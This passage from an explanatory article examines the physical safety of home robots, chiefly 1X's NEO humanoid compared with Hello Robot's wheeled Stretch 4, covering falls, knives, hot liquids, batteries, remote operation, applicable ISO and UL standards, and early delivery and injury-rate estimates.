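Henry Evans, who is paralysed and cannot speak, has tested assistive robots at home for about 15 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026), he said that the first thing he and his caregivers want to know about any robot is where its emergency stop is, and that the button "gets used surprisingly often". A wheeled robot freezes in place when they stop it, but a two-legged one, he said, "collapses on anything under it, including the patient."

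The article is about Stretch 4, a $29,950 robot with a wheeled base and a single extending arm. Evans helped Hello Robot develop it. Hello Robot co-founder Charlie Kemp said that the safety of humanoids in a home "freaks me out". He and co-founder Aaron Edsinger have decades of experience with humanoids, but they now sell a wheeled alternative. Evans's argument is stronger because it comes from using robots. He also asks what legs offer someone who can't walk, since that person's home is already adapted for wheels.

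Hello Robot combines a stable base with sensors. Stretch 4 has laser scanners and cameras to detect people and pets, and The Robot Report quotes Edsinger on "enabling safety through sensing". The base provides intrinsic safety against falling over when the robot stops on a level floor, and the sensors add control-based safety against collisions. A wheeled robot can still tip over at the top of a staircase, and it can't climb stairs.

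Børnich knows the wheeled alternative well from Eve. He later argued that a humanlike body helps a robot learn from video of people, but this benefit must be weighed against the danger of the robot falling on someone, which a wheeled base largely avoids. Much of the learning he describes concerns the upper body, which a robot could have without legs.

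## Dangers that soft hardware leaves, and what has been tested

A robot can hurt someone through the task it performs, even if it never falls. WHYY's *The rise of personal robots* reports that a Unitree G1 accidentally kicked a child in the stomach during a martial arts routine. The G1 weighs only 5 kg more than NEO. A softer robot might have done less harm, but keeping the robot from kicking near a child would have been the surest protection.

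Housework involves heat, blades and heavy objects. Børnich's argument concerns the energy of the robot's moving body, but most of the energy in a kitchen comes from other sources. A litre of boiling water gives off about 250,000 joules as it cools to 40 °C, a thousand times what NEO releases when it topples. Only a fraction of that heat would enter the skin of someone splashed by the water, but a small fraction is enough to cause a serious burn.

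### Knives, kettles and stoves

A knife is dangerous because it concentrates force. If NEO pushes with 45 newtons, the most that 1X lists for its fingertips, a fingertip that spreads this over a square centimetre exerts 0.45 newtons per square millimetre. A blade that puts the same force on one square millimetre exerts a hundred times that pressure. Padding barely helps, because it is behind the knife rather than between the knife and the person. A backdrivable arm helps somewhat, since a person can push it away, but a sharp blade cuts before it meets much resistance. Software could keep the point down and stop the arm when someone comes near. A ban on holding knives would be safer still, but the robot would have to recognise a knife to obey it, even one hidden under soapy water in a sink.

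Soft hardware can make hot drinks more dangerous. If a child runs into a backdrivable arm holding a full mug of tea, the arm gives way, as Børnich intends, and the tea may spill on the child. A stiff arm would hold the mug steadier but hit the child harder. A lid on the mug does more to prevent scalds than either kind of arm. Without a lid, the software has to make the robot carry hot liquids slowly and away from people, or not carry them at all.

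The danger from a dropped load doesn't depend on the robot's own weight. After falling one metre, NEO's maximum load would land with nearly as much energy as the robot itself releases by toppling. Low gearing may make a drop more likely when the power fails, because the arms would give way for the same reason as the knees. The tendons also wear out: 1X lists a life of 100,000 cycles at peak load, which a joint making 100 such movements a day would reach in less than three years. Someone, or some software, has to count the cycles so that the tendon is replaced before it breaks under a load. Limits on weight are easier to enforce than limits on sharpness, because the robot can measure an object's weight through its motors.

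A 30 kg robot is light enough that most adults could shove it out of a doorway during a fire. On a staircase, though, a shove could send it down onto someone below, and people could trip over a robot that has lost power there. Keeping it off the stairs is better. The Robot Report writes that 1X has promised "no go" zones, parts of the home that NEO will never enter. An owner could include the stairs in one.

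The design of NEO's body offers no protection if the robot leaves a stove on. Either software or a person has to track the burner and check it, or the household has to forbid the robot to cook. A stove that switches itself off would protect the household whether a robot or a person left it on.

Light limbs and low gearing also do not reduce the danger of a battery fire. NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours, or about 3 million joules, roughly 12,000 times the energy of a toppling NEO. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), the company builds its packs from aerospace-grade cells and adds electronics that check them 100 times a second. Better cells are a form of intrinsic safety, but the monitoring is control-based.

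### What NEO may handle, and who controls it

Børnich accepts some limits on NEO's tasks. In October 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that NEO couldn't pick up overly heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Nine months later, 1X announced new hands that it said could pour tea from a kettle and use a screwdriver. The company wrote that NEO could now do "virtually any task a human can do with their hands".

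These statements don't necessarily conflict. 1X was describing what the hands can do, which may be more than it will let customers ask for, and the kettle may have been cool. But once the new hands let NEO grip a kettle, its hardware no longer prevents it from pouring boiling water on someone, and only software, an operator or a household rule can. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, found the hands impressive but wrote that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

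For chores that NEO doesn't know, an owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through a virtual-reality headset, which 1X calls Expert Mode. The owner chooses the times and lists the harder tasks that operators may do. The no-go zones apply too, and 1X has said it can blur people in the operator's view. Most of these constraints protect privacy, but scheduling also reduces physical danger, because owners can book chores for when nobody is home. NEO can still hurt a pet, however, or start a fire that nobody is there to notice.

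A remote human operator can use judgement around a knife or a crawling baby, but can't feel much of what the robot touches. Road to VR points out that consumer headsets don't let the wearer feel whether a surface is soft or hard. The connection probably also adds a delay, during which the arm keeps moving. If the connection drops, as it did in Børnich's house, the operator can't help.

Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. They will usually have less practice than 1X's staff, so the robot's own limits on speed and force matter more when an owner is piloting.

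NEO therefore needs control-based safety as well as soft hardware to handle some dangers. 1X says the robot's onboard computer runs AI for "safety-critical functions", along with perception and decisions.

Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies data for AI, argues that if a robot has to rely on avoiding a collision, something went wrong earlier in its decision-making (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). He says robots must learn from every failure in homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. He estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind makers of self-driving cars in building the systems to do this. iMerit would benefit if humanoid makers agreed with him, but his point about decisions applies well to the stove and the kettle, where a collision may never occur.

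### Which safety standards apply

A company can test all this itself, but buyers then have to trust its choice of tests. Safety standards reduce that problem by setting out hazards and requirements in advance, so an independent laboratory can check a product against them. Four documents matter most for a robot like NEO, three from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one from UL, an American safety organisation.

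| Document | What it covers | Status | Does it cover NEO in a home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; a revision covers service robots in homes and businesses | 2014 edition published; revision a final draft in June 2026 | Yes |
| UL 3300 | Consumer and commercial robots for service, information, education and entertainment | Published | Yes |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact limits for industrial robots that work beside people | Published in 2016; ISO has since moved its content into a 2025 industrial standard | No |
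| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | No |

ISO 13482 is the safety standard that fits NEO best. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its approval phase in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets out three steps for most hazards. Designers first make the machine inherently safe, then add safeguards, and then tell users about the remaining danger. Børnich's preference for hardware over software follows the same order. But the draft applies these steps to many hazards that a soft body doesn't address, including extreme temperatures and the robot's autonomous decisions. It also has separate clauses on batteries, power failure and losing balance while carrying a load.

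Two exclusions in that draft could matter for NEO. The draft does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and 1X lists NEO's top running speed as 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. 1X could bring NEO within the scope by capping its speed, and few people need a robot to run that fast at home. The draft also excludes robots made before the new edition's publication. 1X started full-scale production in April 2026, so the new edition may not apply to its earliest robots, although the 2014 edition could.

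ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, addresses robots that may fall when they lose power, but it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Laboratories can already test home robots against ISO 13482, so Brooks's doubt about certifying walking robots is about whether one could pass.

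ISO/TS 15066 is a useful yardstick even though it is for industry. Its limits on force and pressure are based on tests that pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. They are much stricter than limits based on injury. The limit for steady pressure on the face is 65 newtons, about a tenth of the force at which Haddadin and colleagues expect an upper jaw to break. The specification gives no acceptable force for a moving blow to the face or skull, and no limits for children. ISO thoroughly revised its main industrial robot standards in February 2025, as IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* explains, but these still don't cover homes.

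The UL 3300 standard for consumer robots covers fire and electric shock as well as injury from moving parts. Certification under it would therefore provide some evidence about the battery's safety, which collision tests cannot provide.

1X lists no certificate for NEO under any of these standards. Failure First's *1X Technologies*, a short profile of the company, noted that 1X had not published a safety white paper either. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the specifications on its website are only "a general illustration" of the product and not a warranty. Such disclaimers are common, and the final sale terms may commit 1X to more, but for now customers can't treat NEO's Head Injury Criterion score as guaranteed.

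### What outsiders have seen

When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, a 1X operator with a headset controlled it throughout. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). It also twisted its arm while trying to dance the Macarena. Merritt confirms in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025) that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously, and adds that it sometimes falls over.

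This was one reporter's trial without instruments, so it couldn't measure how hard NEO hits. Because a person was controlling the robot, the trial also gives little evidence of how NEO's software would choose what to do. The near-fall is more informative, because NEO almost fell while closing a dishwasher, an ordinary chore that involves leaning forward and pushing, even with a trained person guiding it. 1X has since changed the hands and the software, so a trial today might go better.

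Børnich said at the time that NEO would do most things in the home autonomously when it shipped. A year later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset.

1X's own films of NEO's hands are closer to physical tests. In most of them something hits the hand, but in one the hand slams into Styrofoam, which comes closest to showing the robot hitting a person. Using a crash-test dummy with force sensors instead would have given a force reading to compare with ISO's limits. The company also reports millions of test cycles for its fingers and wrists, but those tests measure durability rather than harm to people.

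A lawsuit against Figure, another humanoid maker, suggests what a company's private tests might contain. Robert Gruendel, a former Figure safety engineer, sued in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that it fired him after he raised safety concerns. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false. Figure's robots are heavier than NEO and designed differently, so even if Gruendel is right, his claims about their force would not apply to 1X's robot. The case is relevant because outsiders learned of the dispute only when he sued. 1X lists an injury score, so it must have some impact measurements, and publishing them would let others check whether they are as reassuring as the score implies.

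### Whether NEOs are in homes yet

Use in homes could eventually show what laboratory tests can't, such as how often a robot leaves a stove on. 1X says customers ordered 10,000 NEOs within five days after orders opened in October 2025. In April 2026 Børnich promised that the first customers would get their robots that year, but the robots then leaving the factory went first to 1X's staff, some of whom were testing them at home. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for deliveries to private customers.

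Sources from autumn 2026 disagree about whether NEO deliveries have begun. Компьютерра reported in a headline on 25 October that humanoids had finally arrived in people's apartments. Nine days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and described its arrival in homes as promised for later in the year. Koetsier is probably right, because his article is newer and the Russian one describes NEO as already on sale, which was true of the pre-orders long before anyone received a robot. So customers probably had no NEOs at the start of November 2026, and 1X has given no count of deliveries since.

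Until customers have robots, they can't have a record of injuries or recalls. The tests in employees' homes provide some experience, but a small trial without accidents proves little. If a group of robots causes no serious injuries, statisticians can estimate the highest rate that is still plausible with a simple rule:

highest plausible rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ years of robot use

If 100 employees each had a NEO for six months, for example, that would make 50 robot-years. Even with no serious injuries in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury a year for every 17 robots. If all 10,000 robots from the first orders ran for a year without a serious injury, the upper limit would fall to about one injury a year for every 3,300 robots.

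The early homes may also be safer than later ones. 1X's employees know the robot well and are all adults, though some may have children at home. According to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 1X hopes NEO will eventually help elderly and disabled people but is still refining those uses. Many elderly and disabled people could not step back from a falling pan, so a good record among the first buyers would not show that NEO is safe for them.
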